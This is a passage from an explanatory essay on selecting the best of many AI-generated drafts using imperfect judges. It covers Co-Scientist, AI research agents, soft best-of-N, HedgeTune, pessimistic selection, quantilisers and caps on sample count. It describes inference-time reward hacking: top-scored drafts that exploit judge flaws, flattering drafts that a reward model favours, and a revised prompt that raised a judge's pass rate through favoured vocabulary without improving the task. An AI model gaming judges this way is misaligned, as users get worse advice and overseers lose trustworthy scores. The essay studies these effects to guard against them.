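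If scores and results are normally distributed, the expected gain from picking the top-rated idea is the correlation between them multiplied by the gain from a perfect judge. A perfect judge choosing among 16 ideas gains 1.77 standard deviations. With a correlation of −0.09, the top-rated idea would be slightly worse than a random one. That estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 24 ideas, and the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.48 to 0.32. Even a correlation of 0.32 would give a gain of only 0.57 standard deviations.

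These estimates may be too pessimistic for an unfiltered pool of ideas. The 24 AI ideas were already a selection from about 200, so the worst were probably gone, and reviewers may be better at spotting a hopeless proposal than at finding the best of several plausible ones. The scores given after the ideas were carried out were also opinions, and noise in them lowers the correlation.

Still, improving the judge helps more here than adding ideas. With 200 distinct ideas and a correlation of 0.1 between the judge's scores and the ideas' quality, the expected gain is 0.27 standard deviations. Doubling the correlation would double the gain. Getting the same increase from a larger pool would take tens of millions of distinct ideas, and the generator produced few new ones after the first few hundred.

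### A tournament of hypotheses

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist, which combines selection with revision. A scientist states a research goal, and several agents built on Gemini models work on it.

1. One agent proposes hypotheses, drawing on published research.
2. Another reviews them and searches the web for evidence that makes them implausible.
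3. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs by simulating a scientific debate, and updates their Elo ratings. An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, rises with a win and falls with a loss, by more when the result is a surprise.
4. A further agent refines hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament.

Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones, and the ratings showed no sign of levelling off. But the ratings come from the system's own comparisons, and Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings aren't based on independent ground truth. Higher ratings therefore show only that newer hypotheses win more of the debates the system judges.

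The researchers also asked biomedical experts to rank the outputs of four AI systems on 11 goals. Co-Scientist came out best, with an average rank of 2.36, but a system ranked at random would average 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues note that the experts' preferences seem to agree with the Elo ratings, but this agreement is between systems. The test didn't compare Co-Scientist's higher-rated hypotheses with its lower-rated ones on the same goal, so it doesn't show whether a scientist who reads only the top of the list is seeing the better hypotheses.

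Some microbiologists had discovered how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species but hadn't yet published the result. They gave Co-Scientist the problem, and its top-ranked hypothesis matched their discovery. When the answer is already known but not public, a hypothesis can be checked right away. But a single question gives little evidence of how often the top-ranked hypothesis is right.

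### When the work is finished

A finished paper should be easier to judge than a proposal because it includes results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also used unpublished work. They gave the central question of each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits and access to graphics processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results on the conference's six-point scale.

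They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors criticised the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing. One agent tested a few signals inside a model, found nothing useful and concluded that no useful signal existed. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

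One of the agents' AI reviewers, a copy of the model that saw only the paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the authors' objections but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Earlier research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found a related weakness in reviews by language models, which concentrate on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do.

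Kirgis and colleagues caution that a reviewer rejecting every paper would have looked just as accurate on the two bad papers. Such a reviewer would be useless for best-of-N, which depends on telling which of two papers is better. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Trusting the most favourable of several reviews is itself a best-of-N choice, so the verdict is likely to be too favourable.

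The study is small, and the authors knew that an AI system had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Each agent submitted one paper, so the study didn't test selection among finished papers. But if most of an agent's papers would score 1 or 2, even a perfect judge would have few good papers to choose from.

Some systems rank finished papers. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) describes a tournament of economics papers in which Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite compares every pair twice, once in each order, and declares a tie if its verdicts conflict. Swapping the order can't remove a preference for a particular style, because that preference would affect both comparisons.

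### Research reports

A research report gathers and interprets existing information, so judging it depends less on future results. Citation checks and fixed rubrics cover part of its quality, but whether its interpretation is insightful is still a matter of opinion.

In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025) tried selecting among candidates at each stage of writing a report instead of only at the end. Their three-stage system turns a table of data into a chart with a written interpretation, with five candidates at each branching point.

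1. It writes descriptions of the data and possible directions for analysis. A judge ranks them and discards the weakest.
2. For each surviving description, it proposes charts. A second judge discards the weakest proposals, and the system draws the rest.
3. For each chart, it drafts interpretations. A third judge discards the weakest, and a final judge scores the complete reports out of 100.

The system discards weak candidates early and uses the saved model calls to start again from the beginning. With the same total number of calls, its reports scored 61.6 on average when it discarded nothing and 65.9 when it kept two of every five candidates. The average dropped when it kept only one. Gan and colleagues suspect that the judges of early stages don't always agree with the final judge, so harsh pruning discards candidates that would have become good reports. Zhang and colleagues' judges had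 similar trouble with unfinished answers. Gan and colleagues' judges still helped, since discarding candidates at random lowered the average score.

In best-of-N, the user receives only the top report, so the highest score matters more than the average. Pruning mostly removed bad reports and barely changed the highest scores. Four people who compared high-scoring reports from different pruning levels could hardly tell them apart.

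The evidence that the judge agrees with people is also limited. In a preliminary test, rankings made with the final judge's instructions had a rank correlation of 0.55 with human preferences, meaning they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. That test used GPT-4o and five reports spread evenly from the lowest score to the highest. The main experiment used a smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, and a judge picking the top report has to distinguish between reports whose scores are much closer together.

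Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, instead kept rewriting the rubric while training an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations.

1. Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and writes some permanent criteria from what it finds.
2. At each step, the generator writes several reports on the question. The rubric writer reads them all, along with the sources they found.
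3. It adds criteria that reward useful new information and criteria that penalise bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate.
4. A judge scores the reports. The system drops any added criterion on which every report scores the same, and keeps those that separate the reports most.

Training raised the model's average score on four sets of research questions from 53.9 to 65.6, close to the 64.9 of OpenAI's much more expensive Deep Research. That gain comes from the training as a whole, so it doesn't show how much changing the criteria helped. The test questions had their own rubrics, which people had written or checked, so the scores can't reflect faults those rubrics omit.

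The method doesn't require training, so a developer could write new criteria after seeing 16 reports from a fixed generator. If one report included an important trial, a new criterion could penalise the 15 that omitted it. But the developer would probably not notice a mistake that all 16 shared, a problem Liu and Wang warn about in rubrics written by comparing drafts. Keeping the criteria that separate reports most could also give noise more influence on selection, because reports may get different marks on a criterion when the judge applies it erratically. Shao and colleagues used evolving rubrics only in training, so they did not test these effects on selection.

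### Testing a few of the ideas

The woman at the laboratory doesn't have to trust a ranking completely. She could run a quick pilot experiment on each idea in a shortlist and spend her three months on one that passes. Suppose one idea in ten would work, and the judge is no better than chance at finding it. She pilots ten ideas, and the pilot gives a positive result for 80% of ideas that work and 20% of those that don't. An idea that passes then has a 31% chance of working, up from 10%, and the increase comes entirely from the pilot.

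A weak pilot is much less useful. If it detected only 30% of the ideas that work, passing would raise an idea's chance of working from 10% to 14%, and if the idea was good, she would probably throw it away. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did something like this. They started with their most ambitious hypotheses and abandoned them within ten hours, after tests on small or artificial datasets.

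Gottweis and colleagues tested shortlists of Co-Scientist's suggestions in the laboratory. Oncologists chose five of the system's 30 top-ranked suggestions of existing drugs for a type of leukaemia, and three of the five slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. When the system had to suggest drugs with no earlier evidence of an effect on the disease, experts chose three and one worked. That drug was 18 times more potent against one line of leukaemia cells than against a non-leukaemia control, but less potent against two other leukaemia lines than against the control.

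The researchers didn't test low-ranked drugs for comparison, so we can't tell from these success rates how much the tournament or the oncologists contributed. Cell tests can also mislead. Binimetinib, one of the three successful drugs from the initial list, had shown limited benefit in an earlier trial with heavily treated patients. Gottweis and colleagues propose it for a different group of patients and stress that cell tests are only an early check.

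Picking the best of ten pilot results also brings back the optimizer's curse. Repeating the winning experiment on fresh data gives a result without that bias, much as hidden tests do in programming. In the woman's case, a second positive pilot with independent errors would raise the chance that her idea works from 31% to 64%. Rerunning the analysis on the original data would add almost no evidence.

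Further experiments also changed conclusions in Kirgis and colleagues' study. One agent tested a rival method with an equal training budget, and the result overturned the agent's main claim. The other repeated its experiment on a second model and seemed to get the opposite finding, until it discovered an error in its statistics. Both agents also supplied code to reproduce their results, but Kirgis and colleagues rejected the papers. Replication can confirm that a result is real without showing that the question was worth asking.

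### Checking old scores against later outcomes

A laboratory could also record every score the judge gives and compare it with how the idea or finding turns out. Si and colleagues suggest training judges on such outcomes, for example from papers with known results. These judges could then rank new ideas without anyone having to carry them out.

Real outcomes are slow to collect. A laboratory would need about 190 completed projects to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between scores and outcomes. At 103 hours each, that is roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. Published results are plentiful, but the judge's training data may include them, and journals publish successes more readily than failures. By the time enough new outcomes arrive, developers will probably have replaced both the generator and the judge.

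The record will also be one-sided if the laboratory carries out only the ideas that the judge ranks highest. It will show which of those ideas failed, but not which of the rejected ones would have succeeded. To find out, the laboratory would also have to carry out some ideas chosen at random, including a few near the bottom of the judge's ranking.

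## Can a different selection rule make large N safe?

A record of outcomes takes years to build, and the woman with the job offer wants advice now. A developer who can't improve the judge in time could still change how the system uses the judge's scores. To limit the harm from a single overrated draft, several newer rules don't always return the one with the highest score.

### Better odds for higher scores

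Soft best-of-N draws N drafts and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(β × score). The number β controls how much the scores matter. At β = 0 every draft has the same chance, and as β grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. The table shows the chances for four of the woman's drafts.

| Draft | Score | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 25% | 8% | 2% | under 0.1% |
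| B | 6 | 25% | 13% | 4% | 0.2% |
| C | 7 | 25% | 21% | 11% | 2% |
| D | 9 | 25% | 58% | 83% | 98% |

If all four scores are right, best-of-4 returns a draft worth 9, while the soft rule with β = 0.5 returns one worth 7.9 on average, which is 1.1 points lower. If draft D is worth only 2, best-of-4 still returns it, while the soft rule averages 3.8, which is 1.8 points higher. The soft rule therefore does better on average only if the chance that D is worth 2 is above 38%.

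With β fixed, adding more drafts eventually stops changing the result. The judge with the 1% defect is again an example, with each draft's position in the ranking (from 0 to 1) as its score. With thousands of drafts, the soft rule with β = 10.5 returns drafts with an average quality of 0.81, while best-of-N almost always returns one of the worthless drafts at the top. But best-of-9 also achieves 0.81 with this judge, so the extra drafts neither help nor hurt the soft rule. With β = 100, its average would be only 0.36.

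### Finding the setting

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, an algorithm for choosing β, or N itself.

1. The developer collects drafts that have both a score from the judge and a trusted measure of quality.
2. The program replaces each judge's score with the draft's position u in the ranking.
3. It calculates how average quality would change if the setting rose slightly.
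4. It returns the setting at which that change is zero.

For best-of-N, the condition is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + N·log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0,

where Q(u) is again the average true quality at position u. For the judge with the 1% defect, the solution is 9.49, which HedgeTune rounds to 9. For soft best-of-N, the condition is that position and quality are uncorrelated among the drafts the rule returns, so a higher position no longer goes with better advice.

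The trusted measure could be a stronger judge that costs too much to run on every request. The developer needs it only for a one-time calibration, but the calibration sample has to include the high-scoring drafts that cause the problem. A random sample of 100 drafts has a 37% chance of including none from the top 1% of scores.

HedgeTune also relies on a theorem that is too strong as stated. Khalaf and colleagues claim that average quality has at most one turning point as N grows, as long as the drafts' true quality is bounded. This fails if the drafts a judge ranks in the bottom half are worthless (quality 0), those from there to the 95th percentile are good (quality 1), and those above are worthless except for the top 0.01%, which are good. Average quality then rises from 0.45 for one draft to 0.75 for four, falls to 0.02 for 100 and rises again to 0.63 for 10,000, so it has more than one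 turning point. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues prove the safer statement that average quality can't have more turning points than Q. If Q has several, the setting at which the change in average quality is zero could be the worst one instead of the best.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of drafts random. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, generates that many drafts and returns the one with the highest score. The returned draft's position has density

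(μu + 1) · exp(μ(u − 1)).

Best-of-Poisson comes very close to the exponential weighting that soft best-of-N approaches with a large pool, but it needs one setting instead of two. When both rules achieve the same average score, their Kullback–Leibler divergences from the generator differ by at most 0.007. Best-of-Poisson is therefore nearly optimal at raising the judge's score for a given divergence, but not necessarily at raising quality. With the 1% defect and an average of 64 drafts, its average quality is 0.51, the same as for best-of-64, so it needs tuning just as much.

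Khalaf and colleagues tested these rules on open-ended requests. In one experiment, they generated 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt and altered the judge's scores so that, within the top few percent, better responses scored lower. When this affected the top 5%, the soft rule with the best β beat best-of-N by about 10% from around 50 drafts onwards. In another, they used 800 everyday requests with 12,600 answers each, and trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, AlpacaRM, which was also the reference judge. Where quality rose and then fell, a well-chosen β kept it at its peak. Some of the small reward models were so poor that the best setting was β = 0, which gives their scores no weight. The results show that tuning works when the developer has the reference judge's scores, but not whether readers would agree with AlpacaRM.

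### A limit that doesn't grow with N

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary best-of-N can fail badly at large N even when the judge is accurate on average. The paper measures the judge's error, called ε here, as the square root of its average squared error on the generator's ordinary drafts, so ε can be small even when the judge makes a large error on a few drafts.

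Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05. The judge could be exactly right on 99% of drafts and overrate the other 1% by 0.5. A set of 100 drafts would then include at least one overrated draft 63% of the time. Or the judge could overrate one draft in 400 by a full point, and a set of 400 would include such a draft equally often. The possible loss therefore grows roughly as ε√N. Knowing ε isn't enough to rule out this loss, though not every judge with that accuracy causes it.

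Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of drafts from the pressure of selection. Let w be how many times likelier selection makes a particular draft. For best-of-N, w can be as high as N. The new rule chooses the weights that maximise

average score − c × ½ · average of (w − 1)²,

where the second average is over the generator's ordinary drafts. Half the average squared difference is called the chi-squared divergence, and c sets the size of the penalty. The penalty targets the judge's mistakes because the average error on returned drafts is at most ε times the square root of the average of w². For best-of-64, that square root is 5.7, so the judge's error on the winner could be almost six times its usual error.

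The algorithm has four steps.

1. The system draws N drafts and scores them.
2. It finds a cutoff such that the average of (score − cutoff)/c is 1, counting any draft below the cutoff as 0.
3. Each draft's value in that average becomes its weight w.
4. The system goes through the drafts in turn and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one it accepts.

For the drafts with scores of 5, 6, 7 and 9, c = 1 gives a cutoff of 6 and weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3. If the system accepts one of these four, it returns draft D (score 9) 75% of the time and draft C (score 7) 25%. With c = 2, D's share falls to 53%.

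The new rule's weights rise linearly with the score, whereas soft best-of-N's rise exponentially. If scores run from 0 to 10 and c = 1, the new rule can multiply a draft's probability by at most 11, whether it draws 100 drafts or a million. An equally strong penalty on Kullback–Leibler divergence gives soft best-of-N with β = 1, which could multiply a rare draft's probability by up to 22,000.

Once N is large enough, the average quality of the returned draft falls short of a chosen ideal by at most a constant times

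√C · ε + c·C + ε²/c.

C measures how rare good drafts are. If the ideal is to return one of the best 0.1% of drafts, C is 1,000. N doesn't appear in the formula, so more drafts can't weaken the guarantee. Huang and colleagues call this property scaling-monotonic. Quality can still fall as N grows if the rule does better than its guarantee at first, but it can't fall below the guaranteed level.

The best value of c is about ε/√C, which makes the expression proportional to √C · ε. Halving the judge's error then halves the limit on the shortfall, whereas it reduces the limit for best-of-N with the best N by only about 37%. No rule can do much better than √C · ε in the worst case. With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, for any rule there is a judge that leaves it at least 0.4 short of the ideal on a scale from 0 to 1.

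Huang and colleagues tested the rule mainly on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with known answers. The table shows the relative change in accuracy compared with a single answer on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Best-of-N chose from 8,192 answers. The new rule had the same number available and used the best c the researchers found.

| Generator | Judge | Highest score | InferenceTimePessimism |
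|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | OASST (weak) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini | ArmoRM (strong) | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Mistral-7B | OASST (weak) | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | ArmoRM (strong) | +63.7% | +53.2% |

The rule prevented harm from a weak judge, but with Mistral-7B it gave up part of the benefit of a strong one. The comparison also favours the rule, because the researchers tuned c but left N at 8,192. When they tuned N too, the two methods performed about equally well. They expected this for answers that are simply right or wrong, where their theory predicts that a well-chosen N is nearly optimal. The rule might have a larger advantage on work with degrees of quality, but their only test of this used 128 requests with GPT-4o mini as the reference judge, and the results were too noisy to show which method was better.

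### Judging by win rate

Block, who co-wrote that study, later reached a more favourable verdict on best-of-N. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure success by win rate, the chance that the returned draft is better than a fresh one. They argue that people can say which of two answers they prefer, but that nobody observes a true numerical score for most open-ended work. They likewise measure the judge's error as the share of pairs it ranks wrongly.

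By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any rule can be in the worst case, apart from a logarithmic factor. A large N is still dangerous. The theorem's upper bound on best-of-N's shortfall includes a term that is at least N times the judge's pairwise error. For a judge that ranks 98% of pairs correctly, this term is at least 1 once N reaches 50, and the theorem then guarantees nothing, because a win rate can't fall short by more than 1.

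The verdicts differ because win rate measures only how often a draft loses, not how bad it is. A slightly dull draft and a draft that tells the woman to break her contract each count as one loss, but the second lowers average quality far more. Win rate may be a reasonable measure for short stories, where a bad choice wastes a few minutes. For advice about a job or a drug, a rare disaster matters more than a narrow loss. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee high average quality.

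They also propose a simpler rule for large N. The system draws N drafts, keeps the N/M with the highest scores (rounding up) and returns one of them at random. It can make any draft at most about M times likelier. (Choosing at random from a top fraction is also the idea behind an older proposal called a quantiliser.) The shortfall in win rate is at most a constant times

(loss from rare good drafts) + M × (pairwise error) + 1/N.

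The first term is the loss caused by the limit. It is large if matching the ideal would require making some drafts much more than M times as likely. Increasing N shrinks only the last term.

Sriraman and Block report no experiments, but the example of the judge with the 1% defect shows how the rule would work. The table gives average quality when M is 8.

| Drafts | Highest score | Random pick from the top eighth |
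|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 256 | 0.08 | 0.86 |

The extra drafts help here. With 64 drafts, the top eight usually contain at most one worthless draft, and a random pick from those eight will probably avoid it. The exact value of M matters little with this judge, since any M from 3 to 20 keeps average quality above 0.77 in a large pool.

The rule uses only the order of the scores. If a judge scores one draft at 1,000 and the rest below 10, soft best-of-N will almost certainly return the outlier, while a random pick from the top eight will return it one time in eight. Sriraman and Block also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can do far worse than their rule when measured by win rate. But M needs tuning too, so they expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where developers don't need quality to hold up at large N.

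### Marking down unfamiliar answers

The rules so far treat two drafts with the same score alike. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes "Caution", a method that also takes the drafts' content into account. It lowers the scores of answers that differ from the reward model's usual inputs, on the assumption that reward models make their worst mistakes on such answers.

1. The generator answers a set of ordinary prompts. Nobody needs to grade the answers.
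2. The reward model reads each answer, and the developer records the numbers that one of its inner layers produces.
3. A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for the ordinary answers.
4. At selection, the predictor tries to do the same for each candidate. A large prediction error suggests an unfamiliar answer.

The system returns the candidate with the highest value of

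score − λ × (prediction error)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a simplified mathematical setting, Yu and colleagues prove that the method beats best-of-N by a margin that grows roughly with the square root of log N. The proof assumes that true quality is a linear function of an answer's features, along with other strong conditions that real text may not meet.

All the tests used tasks with checkable answers. Llama-3.2-3B wrote 512 answers per question, the OASST reward model scored them, and the predictor learned only from answers to GSM8K's training questions. The last column shows accuracy when the system chose the most familiar answer without using the reward model's score.

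| Task | Reward model alone | With caution | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Caution greatly reduced the decline at large N, but accuracy on GSM8K still fell 1.5 points from its peak of 82.6%. On the two harder tasks, the system did best without the reward model's scores.

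Accuracy also depends on what the predictor learns to copy. In one set of tests on GSM8K with 512 answers, accuracy was 81.0% when the predictor copied the reward model's inner layer and at most 74.9% when it copied the output of a random network. A larger predictor copied the reward model more closely but selected slightly worse answers. Yu and colleagues suggest that a predictor can become so good at copying that unfamiliar answers no longer stand out.

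On one GSM8K question, the answer OASST ranked first out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and it ignored the instruction to put the final number after a particular marker. Caution moved it down to 996th. On another question, it moved a short, correct answer that used the marker from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues interpret these changes as a preference for familiar patterns, including the required format. Part of the gain may therefore come from choosing answers that follow the format, which helps on a graded test but has little to do with whether advice is wise.

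### Changing the rule for each request

A developer could use bold selection for some requests and cautious selection for others. Best-of-Tails, from Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, makes this choice from the scores alone. It uses a family of penalties, the Tsallis divergences, that runs from the Kullback–Leibler penalty behind soft best-of-N to the chi-squared penalty behind InferenceTimePessimism. The formula behind the family is a generalised exponential,

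[1 + (α − 1)x]^(1/(α−1)),

which approaches the ordinary exponential of x as α approaches 1 and equals 1 + x when α is 2.

For each request, the method examines how closely the scores cluster near the maximum. Hsu and colleagues put scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and model the chance that a draft scores within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ). If κ is 4, 56% of drafts score above 0.9. If κ is 0.25, only one in 10,000 does. The method selects cautiously in the first case, which they call heavy-tailed, and boldly in the second, which they call light-tailed. It estimates κ with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for measuring a distribution's tail.

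The reasoning starts from a limit on how far the selected draft falls short of the ideal. If the weights w average 1, the parts of the limit that depend on the rule are

2·exp(−N / largest w) + ε · √(average of w²) − (rise in average score).

The first part is the loss from having too few drafts, the second is the possible harm from the judge's errors, and the third is the benefit of selection. Favouring the top scores more strongly increases both the second and third parts. Hsu and colleagues argue that the best balance depends on κ. They report that Best-of-Tails outperformed fixed rules in mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human-preference evaluations, with several generators and reward models.

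"Heavy-tailed" here describes the judge's scores, but in the theory of selection errors it described the judge's mistakes. The scores alone can't show which drafts are overrated. If 56% of the woman's drafts score above 0.9, they may all be good, but a single draft in 10,000 with such a score may be either the best advice or a bad draft that exploits a flaw in the judge. So few high scores would count as a light tail, so the method could strongly favor the top-scoring draft when a rare defect is most dangerous.

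### Would these rules work for advice and stories?

Every rule has a setting that someone has to choose. HedgeTune needs a trusted measure of quality. The formula for c depends on the judge's error and how rare good drafts are, and a developer can't learn either from scores alone. Caution doesn't need graded answers to train its predictor, but choosing λ does. On GSM8K, giving the penalty 60% to 80% of the weight worked best, while on BIG-Bench Hard it was best to ignore the reward model. Yu and colleagues could find these settings only because they had the correct answers. To choose a setting for advice questions, a developer would need people or a reference judge to rate drafts, including high-scoring ones.

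Caution is the only one of these rules that directly penalises originality. Suppose one of the woman's drafts proposes that she and her brother swap cities for a year so that he can look after their father. If no ordinary draft contains anything similar, the predictor may make a large error, and caution would lower the draft's score however good the idea is. Nobody has measured this effect on prose. In a story, caution could penalise the unexpected twist that readers liked in Fein and colleagues' pairs, or the predictor may react mainly to layout and style and barely register the twist.

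The other rules affect originality indirectly, by limiting how often rare drafts are returned. InferenceTimePessimism penalises the overall shift away from the generator, not individual drafts for being unusual. But if only one draft in 1,000 contains the idea of swapping cities, a rule that makes drafts at most eight times likelier will return that idea at most 8 times in 1,000, even if the judge always scores it highest. The same limit applies to rare tricks, so a developer who uses it to get fewer of them will also get fewer rare insights.

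All these rules work best when the judge rarely makes serious mistakes. Suppose the worthless drafts fill the top 20% of scores instead of the top 1%. A random pick from the top eighth would then always be worthless. The best M is about 1.7, which means picking at random from the top 60%. This gives an average quality of 0.40. A random pick from all the drafts would average 0.32, and a flawless judge could get close to 0.8, the quality of the best drafts.

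Caution also handles common mistakes poorly, because common drafts are familiar to the predictor. If half of the generator's drafts for the woman flatter her and the reward model scores flattery highly, the predictor will have learned to reproduce the reward model's response to flattery. Those drafts get little or no penalty, and one of them will probably be selected.

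## Must N be capped, or is a better verifier enough?

A cap on N is cruder than caution or soft selection, but it limits harm even if the judge is useless. Suppose one draft in 10,000 tells the woman with the job offer to resign before she has a signed contract. If the system draws only 16 drafts, that advice stays rare, however highly the judge rates it. The argument against a cap is that a good enough judge would reject the bad draft at any N, so a cap would only keep the system from finding better ones.

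### What a cap guarantees

The argument for a cap has four steps.

1. The generator writes some kind of harmful draft with probability d, which stays the same as the system draws more drafts.
2. Best-of-N can return a harmful draft only if at least one of the N drafts is harmful.
3. If the drafts are independent, the chance of that is 1 − (1−d)^N, which is never more than N·d.
4. A developer can therefore keep the risk acceptable by keeping N small.

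If one draft in 10,000 is harmful (d = 0.0001), best-of-16 returns a harmful draft at most 0.16% of the time, and best-of-1,000 at most 9.5%. These limits hold even for a judge built to pick the worst draft. The simpler limit, N·d, also holds when the drafts aren't independent, because N drafts contain N·d harmful ones on average.

A real judge may do much better than the limit. Beirami and colleagues derive a closed form for best-of-N that gives the exact risk. If the harmful drafts fill the score ranking from position a to position b, on a scale from 0 to 1, best-of-N returns a harmful draft with probability b^N − a^N. The table applies this formula to a generator whose drafts are harmful 1% of the time.

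| Where the judge ranks the harmful drafts | One draft | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the very top | 1% | 15% | 47% |
| Between the 90th and 91st percentiles | 1% | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Between the 50th and 51st percentiles | 1% | under 0.001% | practically 0 |

The cap protects against the case in the top row. In the other two rows, 64 drafts are safer than one, because a better draft nearly always outscores the harmful ones. A cap can never bring the risk below d, the risk of a single draft. That requires a verifier that detects harmful drafts.

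### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor made a similar argument in 2015 for AI systems that choose actions. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by her research institute, MIRI, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market. If its goal doesn't include avoiding market crashes, the most profitable plan may cause one. Taylor's alternative, the quantiliser, ranks actions from a trusted source by estimated value and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

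A quantiliser is at most 1/q times as likely as the trusted source to take any given action. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the source's, for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. Taylor also proved that no rule with this guarantee achieves a higher estimated value.

Best-of-16 has the same worst-case factor as a quantiliser with q = 1/16. The quantiliser's average ranking position is slightly higher, at 0.97 compared with 0.94, but it needs a much larger pool to locate the top sixteenth. Both guarantees limit risk only relative to returning a single unselected draft. A developer willing to return such a draft knows that best-of-16 is at most 16 times as risky, even without knowing d. If one draft is already too risky, the guarantee doesn't show that best-of-16 is safe enough.

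### How rare are harmful drafts?

To turn the relative guarantee into a number, a developer has to estimate d. If people label n drafts and find none harmful, the rate is probably below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no harmful drafts only 4.9% of the time, so finding none in 300 puts the 95% upper limit at about 1%.

That isn't enough for a useful cap. To keep N·d below 1% with 16 drafts, d has to be below one in 1,600, which takes 4,800 clean drafts to show. Labelling only the winners takes a sixteenth as many labels. If 300 winners of best-of-16 include no harmful draft, the harmful rate among winners is probably below 1%. But this result applies only to the judge that picked those winners, while the 4,800 labels would support a cap with any judge.

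The 300 labels also limit how high the harmful rate can be at larger N, provided the judge scores each draft separately. If 64 drafts are split into four batches of 16, the highest-scoring draft overall is also the winner of its batch, so it can be harmful only if at least one of the four batch winners is. A rate below 1% at N = 16 therefore means a rate below 4% at N = 64. At N = 1,600 the limit reaches 100% and is useless.

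The winners should come from 300 different requests. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) shows how much this can matter for systems that answer only when some check passes. In one case, three wrong answers among 1,665 gave an upper limit of 0.47% on the error rate. But those answers covered only 341 problems, and counting each problem once raised the limit to 1.20%. Across eleven such systems, this change raised the limits by a factor of 1.26 to 2.58.

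A few requests can also be very dangerous even when the average is low. Suppose one request in 1,000 produces harmful drafts half the time and the rest are safe. The average d is only 0.05%, but anyone who makes the dangerous request will almost certainly have harmful ones among their 16 drafts.

The argument for a cap also depends on d staying fixed, but training the generator to score well with the same judge can raise it. If d rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the limit for best-of-16 rises from 0.16% to 15%. No cap can restore the original limit, because even a single draft is now harmful 1% of the time.

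Changing the generator's instructions can have a similar effect. Wahi describes an automatically revised prompt that raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary the judge scored highly. The system's precision at finding defects, its actual task, did not improve. Wahi doesn't measure how much such changes raise the risk from later selection, so a developer should estimate d again after any training or prompt revision that uses the judge's scores.

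### Counting the drafts that compete

A limit of N·d is correct only if N counts every draft the final answer was selected from. Suppose the system shows the woman the best of 16 drafts, and she presses "regenerate" five times and keeps her favourite of the six answers. Her answer was selected from 96 drafts, so the limit is 96·d, although the system never drew more than 16 at a time.

She also selects among answers when she regenerates them. If 40% of the winning drafts say "go" and she regenerates until she sees one, she has a 95% chance of getting that advice within six attempts. A cap per answer does little to prevent this, so the developer would have to count all regenerations of the same request toward one cap.

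Some selection may also be hidden from the developer. If a provider's model generates eight answers and returns one each time, a developer who draws 16 answers is in effect selecting from 128.

The risk added by selecting in stages is harder to bound because it depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a system writes a report in three stages and keeps the best of five candidates at each. If one false statement is enough to do harm, and each candidate contains one with probability d, the finished report contains one with probability at most 15·d, compared with at most 3·d without selection. But if the harm requires a particular combination, such as a misleading chart with a caption that hides the problem, selection can make that combination up to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times more likely.

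Even the figure of 15·d assumes that a choice at one stage doesn't make harmful candidates more common at the next. An agent's early actions often affect what it can do later. The same problem arises when a generator revises a draft using the judge's comments. Each version starts from text the judge rated highly, so the d of a fresh draft no longer applies, and counting the versions doesn't give a limit.

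### When a good judge makes a cap unnecessary

Let Q(u) again be the average true quality of drafts at position u in the score ranking, and V(N) the average quality of the winner. Gui and colleagues show that one more draft changes average quality by

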